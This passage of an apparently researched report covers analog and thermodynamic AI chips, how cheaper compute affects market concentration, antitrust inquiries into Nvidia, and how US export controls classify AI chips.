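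Adapting the model to the chip also lowered its quality somewhat. The model averaged 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 41.1% for a conventional model of the same size and 51.1% for a somewhat larger, better-trained model from Alibaba.

Thermodynamic chips use the random motion that other designers try to suppress. Imagine a circuit that can rest in either of two states, +1 or −1, and that heat keeps knocking from one to the other. Engineers can connect two of these circuits so that agreeing takes less energy than disagreeing. Physics then determines how often each combination occurs:

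chance of agreeing ÷ chance of disagreeing = e^(energy difference ÷ thermal energy)

If the energy difference is twice the thermal energy, agreement is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as disagreement, so the pair agrees 88% of the time. A digital chip would have to calculate these odds and generate random numbers to get the same result. With thousands of connected circuits, a chip could sample from complicated probability distributions by letting the circuits fluctuate and reading their states.

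Start-ups such as Extropic and Normal Computing are working on thermodynamic hardware. ARIA funds Normal Computing to build units that invert matrices with networks of coupled oscillators. In 2023, Bramhavar wrote that nobody had yet shown hardware for this kind of matrix inversion or compared it with digital alternatives.

Even an excellent thermodynamic sampling chip would do little for today's language models. They choose each token at random according to a set of probabilities, but nearly all of the computation goes into calculating those probabilities. The chip would be much more useful for a model designed around sampling, but such a model would first have to compete with the best conventional ones.

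### Obstacles to frontier use

Conversion between analog and digital signals limits the savings of most analog designs. Better converters help, but Büchel and colleagues point out that the power and area analog circuits need grow exponentially with their precision. Large models need more conversions because their matrices don't fit into one array. A matrix in Llama 3 with 4,096 rows and columns would fill 256 arrays of 256 by 256 cells. Each of its 4,096 outputs would be the sum of 16 partial results, so the chip would need 65,536 output conversions instead of 4,096.

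Microsoft's machine avoids most of these conversions by keeping the signal analog until the end. This works for networks that repeat the same step until they reach a stable answer. A standard language model passes its data through dozens of different layers, and the signal must be converted for each digital step between them.

Noise lowers average accuracy, and because it differs from chip to chip, the same model can also behave differently on each one. In the IBM simulations, the original Phi-3-mini's mathematics score had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across runs with different random errors. Retraining reduced this to 1 point. Noise also lowered the share of harmful requests the original model refused from 82% to 73%, while the retrained model refused about 81% with noise. An operator with 100,000 analog chips would therefore need to check that the model behaves acceptably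 on all of them, and keep checking as the cells drift.

Memory capacity is probably a harder limit. An in-memory chip needs at least one cell for every weight, and often two, because many designs represent a weight as the difference between two conductances. LongCat-2.0 would need at least 1.6 trillion cells. It uses only 3% of its weights for any one token, so most of the arrays would be idle unless the system served many users at once. Büchel and colleagues suggest stacking memory cells in many layers to fit models of this size. They cite a projection that such a design could be up to a thousand times as energy-efficient as GPUs.

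Besides its weights, a language model stores data about the earlier text in a conversation. This data changes with every token, and the model multiplies the stored values by one another in a step called attention. Analog arrays for fixed weights are unsuited to this, so Karfakis and Gupta leave attention to digital circuits, as does the IBM team. A system with analog chips would therefore probably still need a lot of conventional fast memory, most likely HBM, to run coding agents with very long histories.

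Training is the biggest obstacle to building a frontier model cheaply. With backpropagation, the standard method, the computer runs the model on an example and measures the error. It then works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly. It repeats this many times.

Analog cells are bad at recording small changes to a weight. If a cell can hold 100 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.02, so the cell can't register a change of 0.0001. About 200 such changes in the same direction would add up to one step. Errors in the backward calculation can also push weights in the wrong direction.

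Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, save up small weight changes until they are large enough to write to a cell. They also leave the original model's weights alone and train only a small set of additional ones. This improved Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights under noisy conditions. The method is useful for adapting a finished model, but that is still far from training one from scratch. Büchel and colleagues call analog in-memory computing "rather unsuitable for training".

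Every language model in these experiments learned its original weights on digital chips, as did Microsoft's image classifier. Cheap analog inference would therefore reduce only part of AI companies' costs. Serving customers made up less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, although some of the rest also went on inference, such as generating text for reinforcement learning.

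### Why cheap multiplication saves less than it seems

Even a perfect multiplier improves only the part of a system that does the multiplying. If multiplication accounts for a share *f* of the energy and becomes *s* times cheaper, then:

new total = (1 − f) + f ÷ s

If multiplication takes 60% of a system's energy and that energy is cut by a factor of 1,000, the new total is 0.4 + 0.0006, or about 40% of the original. The system then uses about 2.5 times less energy. Most of this gain comes from the first tenfold cut, which alone reduces the total by a factor of 2.2.

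| Share of energy spent on multiplication | Total saving if it becomes 10 times cheaper | Total saving if it becomes 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.9-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 91-fold |
| 99.9% | 9.9-fold | 500-fold |

ARIA seems well aware that meeting its target requires changing almost the whole system. It warned in its September article that an improvement in one component may disappear, or become more valuable, when engineers assess the whole rack, and it has funded work on networks and system simulation from the start.

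The 60% figure is illustrative and may be too low for in-memory computing, which saves energy on moving weights as well as on multiplying. If those two tasks together used 90% of the energy, the total saving could approach tenfold, but converters, attention and communication between chips would offset some of that saving.

Electricity is such a small part of a Rubin GPU's total cost of ownership that cutting its use by a factor of 2.5 would directly reduce that cost by only about 3%. The benefit is larger where a data center can't get a bigger grid connection, because its owner could run 2.5 times as many chips on the same power supply, if enough chips were available.

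A new chip's cost advantage also has to last until the chip reaches the market. Two more steps like the one from the GB200 to Rubin would cut Nvidia's cost per rated operation by 70%, more than cancelling a 2.5-fold advantage.

### Low precision, new algorithms and older factories

Supporters of analog computing have a good reply to the objection that it is imprecise. Digital chip designers have found that language models work well with very few bits per number, and Nvidia's newest GPUs calculate with 4-bit numbers. If models don't need exact arithmetic, an analog chip's imprecision matters less.

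However, low precision makes digital chips cheaper too. The IBM researchers' retrained Phi-3-mini scored 66.2% with simulated analog errors and 66.6% with ordinary 4-bit weights, which a digital chip could run. The same retraining prepares a model about equally well for either kind of chip, so analog chips should be compared with the best 4-bit digital hardware. Some of the most impressive efficiency figures come from comparisons with older or higher-precision GPUs.

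Equilibrium propagation is one new training method that could remove the need for backpropagation. A physical network first settles into a low-energy state for a given input. The trainer then pushes the network's output slightly toward the correct answer and lets the network settle again. The difference between the two states at each connection's ends is enough to determine how to adjust that connection, without a separate backward calculation. An analog chip could in principle do all of this with its own physics.

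ARIA has funded Rain AI to scale up methods of this type, Cornell University to develop training algorithms for imprecise analog hardware, and King's College London to work on spiking networks that learn without backpropagation. When Bramhavar proposed the programme, no one had shown that these alternatives worked at scale or on transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. A frontier lab would take a big risk by using one of them for a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

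Changing the model may be easier than changing the training method. LLaDA tolerates analog errors better than Llama 3, and the model on Loihi 2 uses no matrix multiplication. GPUs can train both kinds, so a lab could develop such a model on its existing hardware and move only inference to the new chips, though it would have to accept any loss of quality from the design.

The argument about older factories is the most relevant to the concentration of chip manufacturing. Feng and colleagues' analog chips use a 28 nm process, which is several generations behind Nvidia's and available from many more foundries. Microsoft used consumer-grade parts. Artilux (2026), a Taiwanese company, claims that its planned optical-electronic chip can do over 12,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second without an advanced process or active cooling, but it was still developing the chip when it announced this.

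Designs made on older processes can still depend on newer technology. Each flash chip in Feng and colleagues' cluster is bonded to a control chip made on a 12 nm process. Artilux's design reads its inputs and weights from external memory, so running a large model quickly could require HBM, nearly all of which is made by three companies.

Conventional digital chips can also be made in older factories, as Groq's first chip was. An analog chip would have to be considerably cheaper or more efficient than such a digital chip to justify its extra noise and new software.

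## Economic theory and competition inquiries: who gains when compute gets cheaper

If computing power became ten times cheaper for everyone, small AI developers could train models that only rich companies can afford today. The rich companies could also get ten times as much computing power for the same money, so they would keep their lead. Cheaper hardware narrows the gap only if something stops the leaders from taking full advantage of it.

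### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions, from money into computing power and from computing power into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h is the number of operations a given sum of money buys, which depends on the hardware, and f_a is the performance a developer gets from those operations, which depends on the training method. Cheaper chips raise f_h, so a given level of performance costs less and more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect).

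If the price of compute falls tenfold, an entrant that can spend $100 million on training gets what $1 billion used to buy, and a leader that can spend $10 billion gets what $100 billion used to buy. The leader still has 100 times as much computing power.

The entrant does gain from the lower price. Call the computing power that $100 million bought at the old price one unit, and suppose it takes 5 units to train a model that writes working software and 500 to train one that does original research. At the old price, only the leader could train the programming model, and nobody could train the research model. At the new price, the entrant can buy 10 units and train the programming model too, but only the leader, with 1,000 units, can train the research model. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to face little competition in each new capability until prices fall further.

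The figures they cite show both effects. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the cost of the best models rose. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

### What would change the ratio

The 100-to-1 ratio holds only if both developers can buy the cheaper chips, keep their budgets the same and use all the extra computing power. The table shows how the ratio changes in other cases.

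| Situation | Entrant's units | Leader's units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old price | 1 | 100 | 100 to 1 |
| Price falls tenfold for both | 10 | 1,000 | 100 to 1 |
| Same, but the leader can't get more electricity | 10 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Same, but the leader triples its budget | 10 | 3,000 | 300 to 1 |
| Only the leader has the cheaper chip | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 |

In the electricity case, the new chips cost less but use as much power per operation as the old ones. A leader that already uses all the power it can get then saves money but can't expand. This would help entrants, but they need more electricity too. If the leader uses 1 gigawatt, the entrant has to go from 10 megawatts to 100. The OECD reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have bought stakes in energy suppliers or signed long-term contracts with them, with some of the money going to restart nuclear plants. A power shortage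 could therefore hold back newcomers more than leaders.

A shortage of data could have a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that AI developers might run out of high-quality text by 2026. Extra compute for training on text would then be worth less to the leaders, but they can instead use it for reinforcement learning, in which models generate much of their own training material.

Companies that design their own chips don't have to share the savings equally with outside customers. SemiAnalysis' cost estimates imply that Google gets at least 25% more computing power per dollar from its Ironwood TPU than customers do. Pilz and colleagues say that a company's own teams also usually get new chips first.

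Diminishing returns help entrants catch up less than one might expect. Suppose a model's error falls by 11% each time its developer uses ten times as much computing power. If the entrant's error is 1.00 and the leader uses 100 times as much computing power, the leader's error is 0.79. If prices then fall tenfold and both buy ten times as much, their errors fall to 0.89 and 0.71, and the gap shrinks only from 0.21 to 0.18. Prices would have to fall about a millionfold to halve the gap.

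Entrants catch up much faster where better performance stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a richer developer has since had little to gain from improving it. Even in such markets, a leader may keep its customers by building its model into products they already use. In financial trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a small lead can stay valuable indefinitely.

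A new kind of chip that was profitable in small volumes would also increase the number of chip designers. A custom chip with $2 billion of fixed costs may have to replace more than 100,000 GPUs to pay for itself. If the fixed costs were $20 million, replacing about 1,000 might be enough, and many more companies could afford their own design. Analog chips made in older factories might eventually allow this, though nobody has shown that they can. The leading AI labs could buy such chips too, so the ratio of their compute to that of smaller labs might not change.

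### Why cheaper compute may not reduce concentration

Vipra and Korinek argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning one company can serve all customers more cheaply than several can. They expect stronger competition among models behind the frontier.

The main reason is that training is a fixed cost. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a company with 1 million has to recover $1,000, or $990 more. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper and both companies train the same model as before, that gap falls to $99 per customer, but it stays at $990 if both still spend the full $1 billion to train a better model.

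*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggests that companies would spend what they save on cheaper computing power. When the price fell in its simulation, every company moved to a more complex system that needed more computation. The paper also models a feedback loop in which more use brings more data and a better model. If this loop is strong enough, the market goes from several competitors to one. These results depend on how the simulation represents AI production, and the several labs now competing at the frontier show that this outcome isn't inevitable.

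A better chip could also replace one dominant chip designer with another if a single company owned the patents. A hypothetical optical chip might do the work of a $32,000 B200 but cost $1,000 to make. If Nvidia kept its price unchanged, the patent owner could charge $30,000, and buyers would save only 6%. Nvidia would probably cut its price, but it couldn't go below its production cost of about $6,400 for long. The patent owner could then charge $6,000 and take most of the market. Buyers would save 81%, but they would again depend on one company, whose 83% gross margin would be higher than Nvidia's.

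Patents loosen the market only if their owner licenses them widely. According to the OECD, refusing to license intellectual property breaks competition law only in exceptional circumstances, typically when the owner is dominant and others need the technology to compete in another market. ARM licenses its processor designs to many chip companies. Open licensing like this is valuable, but a change of owner can threaten it. Nvidia agreed to buy ARM for $40 billion in 2020 and gave up in February 2022, after authorities in the US, UK and EU objected that Nvidia could restrict rivals' access to ARM's technology.

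### The state of the inquiries

High market shares alone don't break competition law. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers. The OECD likewise treats profits like Nvidia's as a reward for innovation, at least initially. In most cases, an authority has to define a market, then show that the company dominates it and has abused that position.

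The OECD's 2025 study is a background paper for competition officials and makes no finding against any company. In each of three parts of the supply chain (advanced lithography, AI chip manufacturing and GPUs for AI), it cites reports that a single company had more than 80% of the market. The study attributes this partly to high capital costs, economies of scale, long lead times and proprietary software. At the time, no authority had completed an enforcement case about AI infrastructure, and none appeared to have carried out a market study devoted to AI chips.

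Regulators in the US, the EU, France, China, Britain and South Korea have scrutinized Nvidia in recent years, according to *Американскиот производител на чипови под лупа во ЕУ* (2024), a report in the Macedonian newspaper Nezavisen Vesnik. The table shows the state of the US, EU, French and Chinese inquiries.

| Authority | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Acquisitions, investments, sales practices and pressure on customers | Continuing in November 2026 |
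| European Commission | Links between sales of GPUs and networking equipment, and the wider AI supply chain | No formal case in March 2026 |
| French competition authority | Nvidia's conduct in the GPU market | Investigation almost complete in July 2026 |
| Chinese market regulator | Conditions attached to Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox | Preliminary finding of a violation in September 2025 |

The US inquiry is the broadest. It began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Investigators have recently asked about Nvidia's $12.93 billion agreement to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They have also examined its December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers.

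It is doubtful that the department would bring a case. In November 2026 Trump pressed Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Attorney General Todd Blanche then said he had no reason to call Nvidia anything but a good corporate citizen. L.A. Times' *Trump's Nvidia intervention raises questions about corporate impunity* (2026) describes concern that companies the president favors will escape ordinary regulation. However, The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) reports that the antitrust reviews of Nvidia's deals continued after Huang's return. UNN's *The United States is investigating Nvidia* reports that Blanche confirmed on December 6 that the department was investigating Nvidia, but not over probable crimes. He didn't say whether he meant the antitrust inquiry.

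The European Commission sent questionnaires to Nvidia's customers and competitors in late 2024, according to Nezavisen Vesnik. If it opened a formal case and found a violation, it could fine Nvidia up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue, or about $46 billion if revenue stayed at the latest quarter's level for a year. Investor.bg's *Антимонополните органи на ЕС проучват „цялата“ AI дейност на Big Tech* reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said in March 2026 that her officials were examining the whole AI supply chain.

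The French authority was already preparing charges in 2024, according to the same Macedonian report. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the authority was close to a formal ruling two years later.

China's case goes back to Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020. The European Commission approved the deal without conditions because it thought any bundling would affect only a small part of the GPU market. China's regulator saw a greater risk and required Nvidia to supply customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms and to keep its products compatible with competitors' products. The current case is hard to separate from the dispute over chip exports, since Beijing has also been discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

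### Bundling, allocation and investment

**Bundling** ties a product that customers can't easily replace to one that they can. Nvidia's customers need networking equipment as well as GPUs. US investigators have asked whether Nvidia charges more for networking if a customer buys AI chips from AMD or Intel, according to Portfolio's *Lapinformációk szerint vizsgálatot indított az Nvidia ellen az amerikai igazságügyi minisztérium* (2024). If a company saved $2 million by buying some AMD chips, a 20% price increase on $10 million of networking equipment would add $2 million and cancel the saving.

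Nvidia told reporters that its products can be sold separately and used in many combinations, and that it supports open industry standards. This answers the claim that Nvidia forces customers to buy a package, but it doesn't settle whether the separate prices make buying from a competitor pointless.

Loyalty discounts can exclude a competitor in the same way. Suppose a cloud company needs 1,000 accelerators and could use AMD's chips for 100 of them. Nvidia charges $32,000 each but offers 5% off the whole order if the company buys only from Nvidia. All 1,000 would then cost $30.4 million. Buying 900 from Nvidia at full price would cost $28.8 million, so AMD would have to sell its 100 chips for at most $16,000 each to match the offer. If Nvidia's discount were 10%, AMD would have to give its chips away.

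Nobody has shown that Nvidia offers such terms, but US investigators have looked for them. In 2024 they were examining whether Nvidia penalized customers that didn't use its chips exclusively, and whether it gave loyal ones special prices and earlier deliveries, according to Engadget's *DOJ subpoenas NVIDIA as part of antitrust probe regarding AI processors*. Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. The benchmark results support the claim about merit for many workloads, but a company with the best product can still use illegal discounts.

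**Allocation** matters because demand exceeds supply. A customer that has to wait six months for GPUs may lose more than it could save by buying some chips elsewhere. The OECD cites a British inquiry's example of a cloud provider that lowered its forecast of AI revenue for 2025, largely because Nvidia had delivered chips late. Customers could worry that buying from AMD would move them down the queue even if Nvidia never threatened them. Such favoritism would be hard to prove, because an order delayed for that reason looks much like one delayed by a shortage.

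Equity stakes in customers can make Nvidia's hardware easier to afford and rivals' hardware harder to sell. In September 2025, Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. It also agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy, through 2032, any computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave couldn't sell.

A high margin makes it cheaper for a chip designer to invest in its customers. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a cloud company that spends it all on Nvidia hardware, the hardware costs Nvidia only about $250 million to produce. A competitor with a 50% margin would have to spend $500 million on production to get a stake of the same size. But when chips are scarce, Nvidia could have sold the same hardware to someone else for cash, so the stake costs it the full $1 billion.

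These deals also give young companies computing power they couldn't otherwise afford. AMD has promised shares to customers and Broadcom has guaranteed customers' debts, so investigators can't treat financial support as abusive in itself. They would need evidence that Nvidia's money came with exclusivity terms, or that it kept competitors from reaching enough customers.

### The Groq license and Hugging Face

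A company that buys another above a certain size usually has to notify the authorities and wait for their approval. Licensing a company's technology and hiring its leaders, as Nvidia did with Groq, often avoids automatic review. CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* values the deal at $17 billion, less than the $20 billion first reported.

The Justice Department began investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq shortly after it was announced in December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. The department wants to know whether Nvidia structured the deal as a license to avoid scrutiny. It could fine the company but probably wouldn't undo the deal. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal have called deals of this kind "de facto mergers". An Nvidia spokesman replied that the Groq deal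 rewards entrepreneurs, benefits consumers and respects inventors' and workers' freedom to pursue their dreams.

In August 2026 Groq announced a $350 million funding round in which Nvidia planned to take part. The round suggests that Nvidia's earlier deal with Groq didn't close down a competitor, but Nvidia's investment would also make it a part-owner of what is left of Groq.

A dominant company can have a stronger reason than anyone else to acquire a promising rival's technology. Suppose Nvidia would earn $100 billion a year without a certain start-up but only $70 billion if the start-up competed with it, because prices would fall. If the start-up would earn $10 billion a year, buying it would be worth $10 billion a year to another investor but $30 billion a year to Nvidia. Nvidia may simply have wanted Groq's fast inference chip, which it has since added to the Rubin platform. Customers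 therefore did get the technology, but they may have lost a separate company that would have used it to undercut Nvidia.

The Hugging Face deal raises a different concern, because Hugging Face doesn't make chips. Investigators have asked whether owning the site would give Nvidia control over how developers find and distribute AI models. Nvidia could, for example, make models easier to run on its own GPUs than on AMD's. Huang has promised that the site will stay open to all computing platforms and won't require Nvidia's chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. The promise doesn't rule out subtler advantages, such as better default settings for Nvidia's hardware.

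### Remedies and the case for waiting

Merger control is the remedy best suited to encouraging rival hardware, because it keeps potential competitors independent while they develop. The ARM case suggests it can work. Authorities would also need the power to review deals like the one with Groq, and several countries now let them review deals below the usual size thresholds. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI company Inflection counted as a merger, though it found no likely harm to competition. The OECD warns that using such powers too often could leave companies unsure which deals are safe. Frequent use might also discourage investors who hope to sell a start-up to a large company.

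Opening CUDA might change less, though it sounds more direct. An authority could require Nvidia to publish the code or allow programs written for CUDA to run on other chips. But Nvidia's engineers tuned its libraries for Nvidia's hardware, so the same code could still run slowly on an AMD GPU. AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are already open source, and its main problems are testing and tuning. If AI agents can soon move software between chips in days, the problem may also have shrunk by the time the remedy takes effect.

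The OECD study describes two further difficulties. A rule that Nvidia must license its technology on "fair" and "reasonable" terms would force regulators to decide what the company's research spending is worth. Making CUDA an open standard could entrench Nvidia, since competitors would have to follow a design Nvidia created for its own chips. The OECD suggests that governments could instead support open-source alternatives.

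Public purchasing could help a new chip designer more than a lawsuit against an established one. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department and NASA were among the first big customers for integrated circuits, and their orders helped young companies expand production. A start-up with $2 billion of fixed costs and a 50% gross margin on a $12,800 chip would have to sell about 310,000 chips, worth $4 billion, to break even. The EU has earmarked €20 billion for large AI computing centers, so it could in principle place an order of that size.

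Public buyers might pay for a bad chip or, more likely, avoid that risk by ordering from Nvidia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in November 2026 that Europe depends heavily on a few American companies for AI chips and should learn to design and make its own, according to *مسئولة أوروبية* (2026), from the Arabic-language news site El Balad. A preference for European suppliers could support new designers, but it could also protect a weak one from competition.

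The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, whom the OECD cites, doubt that early intervention is necessary. They argue that a company that is strong in one part of the AI industry wants the other parts to be cheap and competitive, so it has a reason to enter them. Google's TPU and OpenAI's chip with Broadcom fit this argument. Hagiu and Wright think there could eventually be at least seven large companies that each operate at several levels of the industry.

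Recent experience somewhat supports waiting. Google's share of the computing power shipped roughly doubled between early 2024 and mid-2026, while the US inquiry was still collecting information. Competition cases can take much longer than a chip generation. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for loyalty rebates that hurt AMD, and litigation over the fine lasted until 2024, when the EU's highest court upheld its annulment. By then GPUs had replaced Intel's processors as the most important chips for AI.

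Waiting for competition works only if the rivals survive. An authority can investigate discounts years later and order a company to stop them, but it can rarely rebuild a start-up whose engineers have left. So even someone who expects competition to solve most of the problem has reason to be stricter about acquisitions than about technical standards.

More competition among chip designers would still leave buyers exposed to the companies that supply all of them. Between 1998 and 2002, Samsung, Hynix, Micron and several other manufacturers fixed the price of computer memory. Samsung paid a $300 million fine in the United States and Hynix paid $185 million, while Micron got immunity in Europe for reporting the cartel. Those three companies now make nearly all the world's HBM. The OECD considers collusion less likely while a technology is changing quickly, as HBM still is, and more likely once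 competing products become interchangeable.

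## Export control law: which chips the rules reach

American export law controls AI chips mainly by how fast they calculate, so a rival to Nvidia doesn't avoid the controls just by selling something other than a GPU. The law is less clear about analog and optical chips, because its main rule covers chips with "digital processing units" but doesn't define the term.

### How the law measures a chip

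The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods that may need an export license. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. BIS set the entry's thresholds in October 2023 and reprinted it in a February 2025 correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS changed the surrounding rules in November 2026, but two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), list no change to the thresholds.

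The entry rests on two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so the formula counts it as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the rules use the one that gives the highest TPP.

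The applicable die area counts only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Nearly all processes at about 16 nm and below use them, while older ones such as 28 nm generally use flat transistors.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
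| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps, on a die of 814 square millimeters:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,800

performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Both results are more than three times the highest threshold. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for sparse matrices, in which the chip can skip some zeros, but BIS counts only the ordinary speed.

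Google's Ironwood TPU can do about 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

TPP = 2 × 2,307 × 8 ≈ 36,900

That is nearly eight times the threshold in the first paragraph, so its die area doesn't matter. By the same method, Amazon's Trainium2 has a TPP of about 10,600 and AMD's MI300X about 20,900. A note lists GPUs, TPUs, neural processors and application-specific chips as examples of what the entry covers.

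Entry 3A090 also wouldn't apply to a video-game GPU with a TPP of 3,000 that Nvidia didn't design or market for data centers.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that BIS added performance density to stop buyers from getting around the limit with many smaller chips. A data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. If the die is 400 square millimeters, the density is 5.0 and the chip falls in the weaker group, 3A090.b. At 700 square millimeters, the density is 2.9 and the chip falls under neither. A designer can therefore avoid the controls by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but this makes the chip more expensive.

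Neither measure accounts for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory can let it run a language model nearly twice as fast. A rival chip with modest arithmetic speed and very good memory could therefore be more useful for inference than its legal rating suggests.

### Do analog and optical chips count?

The rules are easy to apply to digital chips of unusual design. An in-memory processor that uses ordinary digital arithmetic is covered if it is fast enough, and the entry names in-memory processors as an example. Intel's Loihi 2 spiking chip is also digital, so its resemblance to nerve cells does not exempt it.

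Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" that reach its thresholds, wording that may not cover chips that multiply with currents or light. Optical chips can count as integrated circuits, since 3A090 refers to a note elsewhere in the list for examples, and that note already included optical integrated circuits in the 2001 edition of the *Commerce Control List*. But an optical multiplier isn't obviously a digital processing unit.

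Most analog chips also contain digital circuits, so the text supports two readings. An exporter could argue that the digital units alone have to reach a TPP of 4,800, so a small digital controller beside a large analog array isn't enough. BIS could answer that its definition adds up TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". It could add that some of the in-memory processors it names are analog.

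The original version of the entry, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), had a separate paragraph for analog and multi-level computing units. It multiplied their trillions of operations a second by 8 and applied the same limit of 4,800. In 2023 BIS removed that paragraph and three others. The removal is unlikely to have been a deliberate exemption, because BIS presented it as a simpler way to calculate performance and wrote that the new paragraphs expanded the scope of control. An exporter could still infer from it that analog chips are no longer controlled.

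| Kind of chip | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|
| GPUs, TPUs and other digital accelerators | Settled: covered if they reach a threshold |
| Digital in-memory and spiking chips | Settled in principle: covered if they reach a threshold |
| Analog or optical arrays with digital processors on the same chip | Open |
| Analog or optical chips without a digital processor | Probably outside, though BIS may disagree |
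| Thermodynamic chips that only sample | Probably outside, because they do no multiply-accumulate steps |

Even if BIS decided that analog units count, it would still have to choose how to measure them, because a voltage or a beam of light has no bit length. BIS could use the precision of the converters that feed the chip, or go back to counting every operation as 8 bits. A chip with 4-bit converters would have twice the TPP under the second method as under the first.

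Microsoft's optical computer is an assembly of separate diodes, pixel panels and detectors, so it is hard to call it an integrated circuit. BIS controls complete computers under a related entry, 4A090, but only if they contain a 3A090 chip. If a server's optical part is separate from its digital chips, BIS might have to judge each digital chip on its own.

A chip outside 3A090 can still be subject to other controls. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a license to receive even ordinary American technology. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay about $36 million for supplying Huawei, without a license, with automotive software and sensors of a type used in phones and cars. An optical accelerator that relied on American technology could also need a license for Huawei, whatever its TPP.

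### Controls on foundries, memory and equipment

BIS also regulates chip designers' suppliers. Of these rules, the foundry checks matter most to a rival designer outside China, because they can apply to any company that sends an advanced design to TSMC or Samsung.

Under rules BIS introduced in January 2025, foundries and chip packaging companies must generally presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers if it is made on a 16/14 nm or newer process, or with non-planar transistors. Huawei's purchases from TSMC through a shell company show why a customer's assurances may not be enough.

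The 2025 text gives foundries and packagers three ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized", and it provides the chip's TPP and performance density.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the same thing.

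For a chip without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the transistor density of its process by the die area. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a die of 320 square millimeters would have about 32 billion, which is too many for a chip with HBM but acceptable in 2027 for one without it. Digital designs that avoid HBM therefore get a modest legal advantage as well as a simpler supply chain.

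In November 2026 BIS reduced these options for designers in places where advanced chips need a license. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) says the change sharply restricts the fast track through approved packagers and is intended to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries. The change could also reduce business for Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies.

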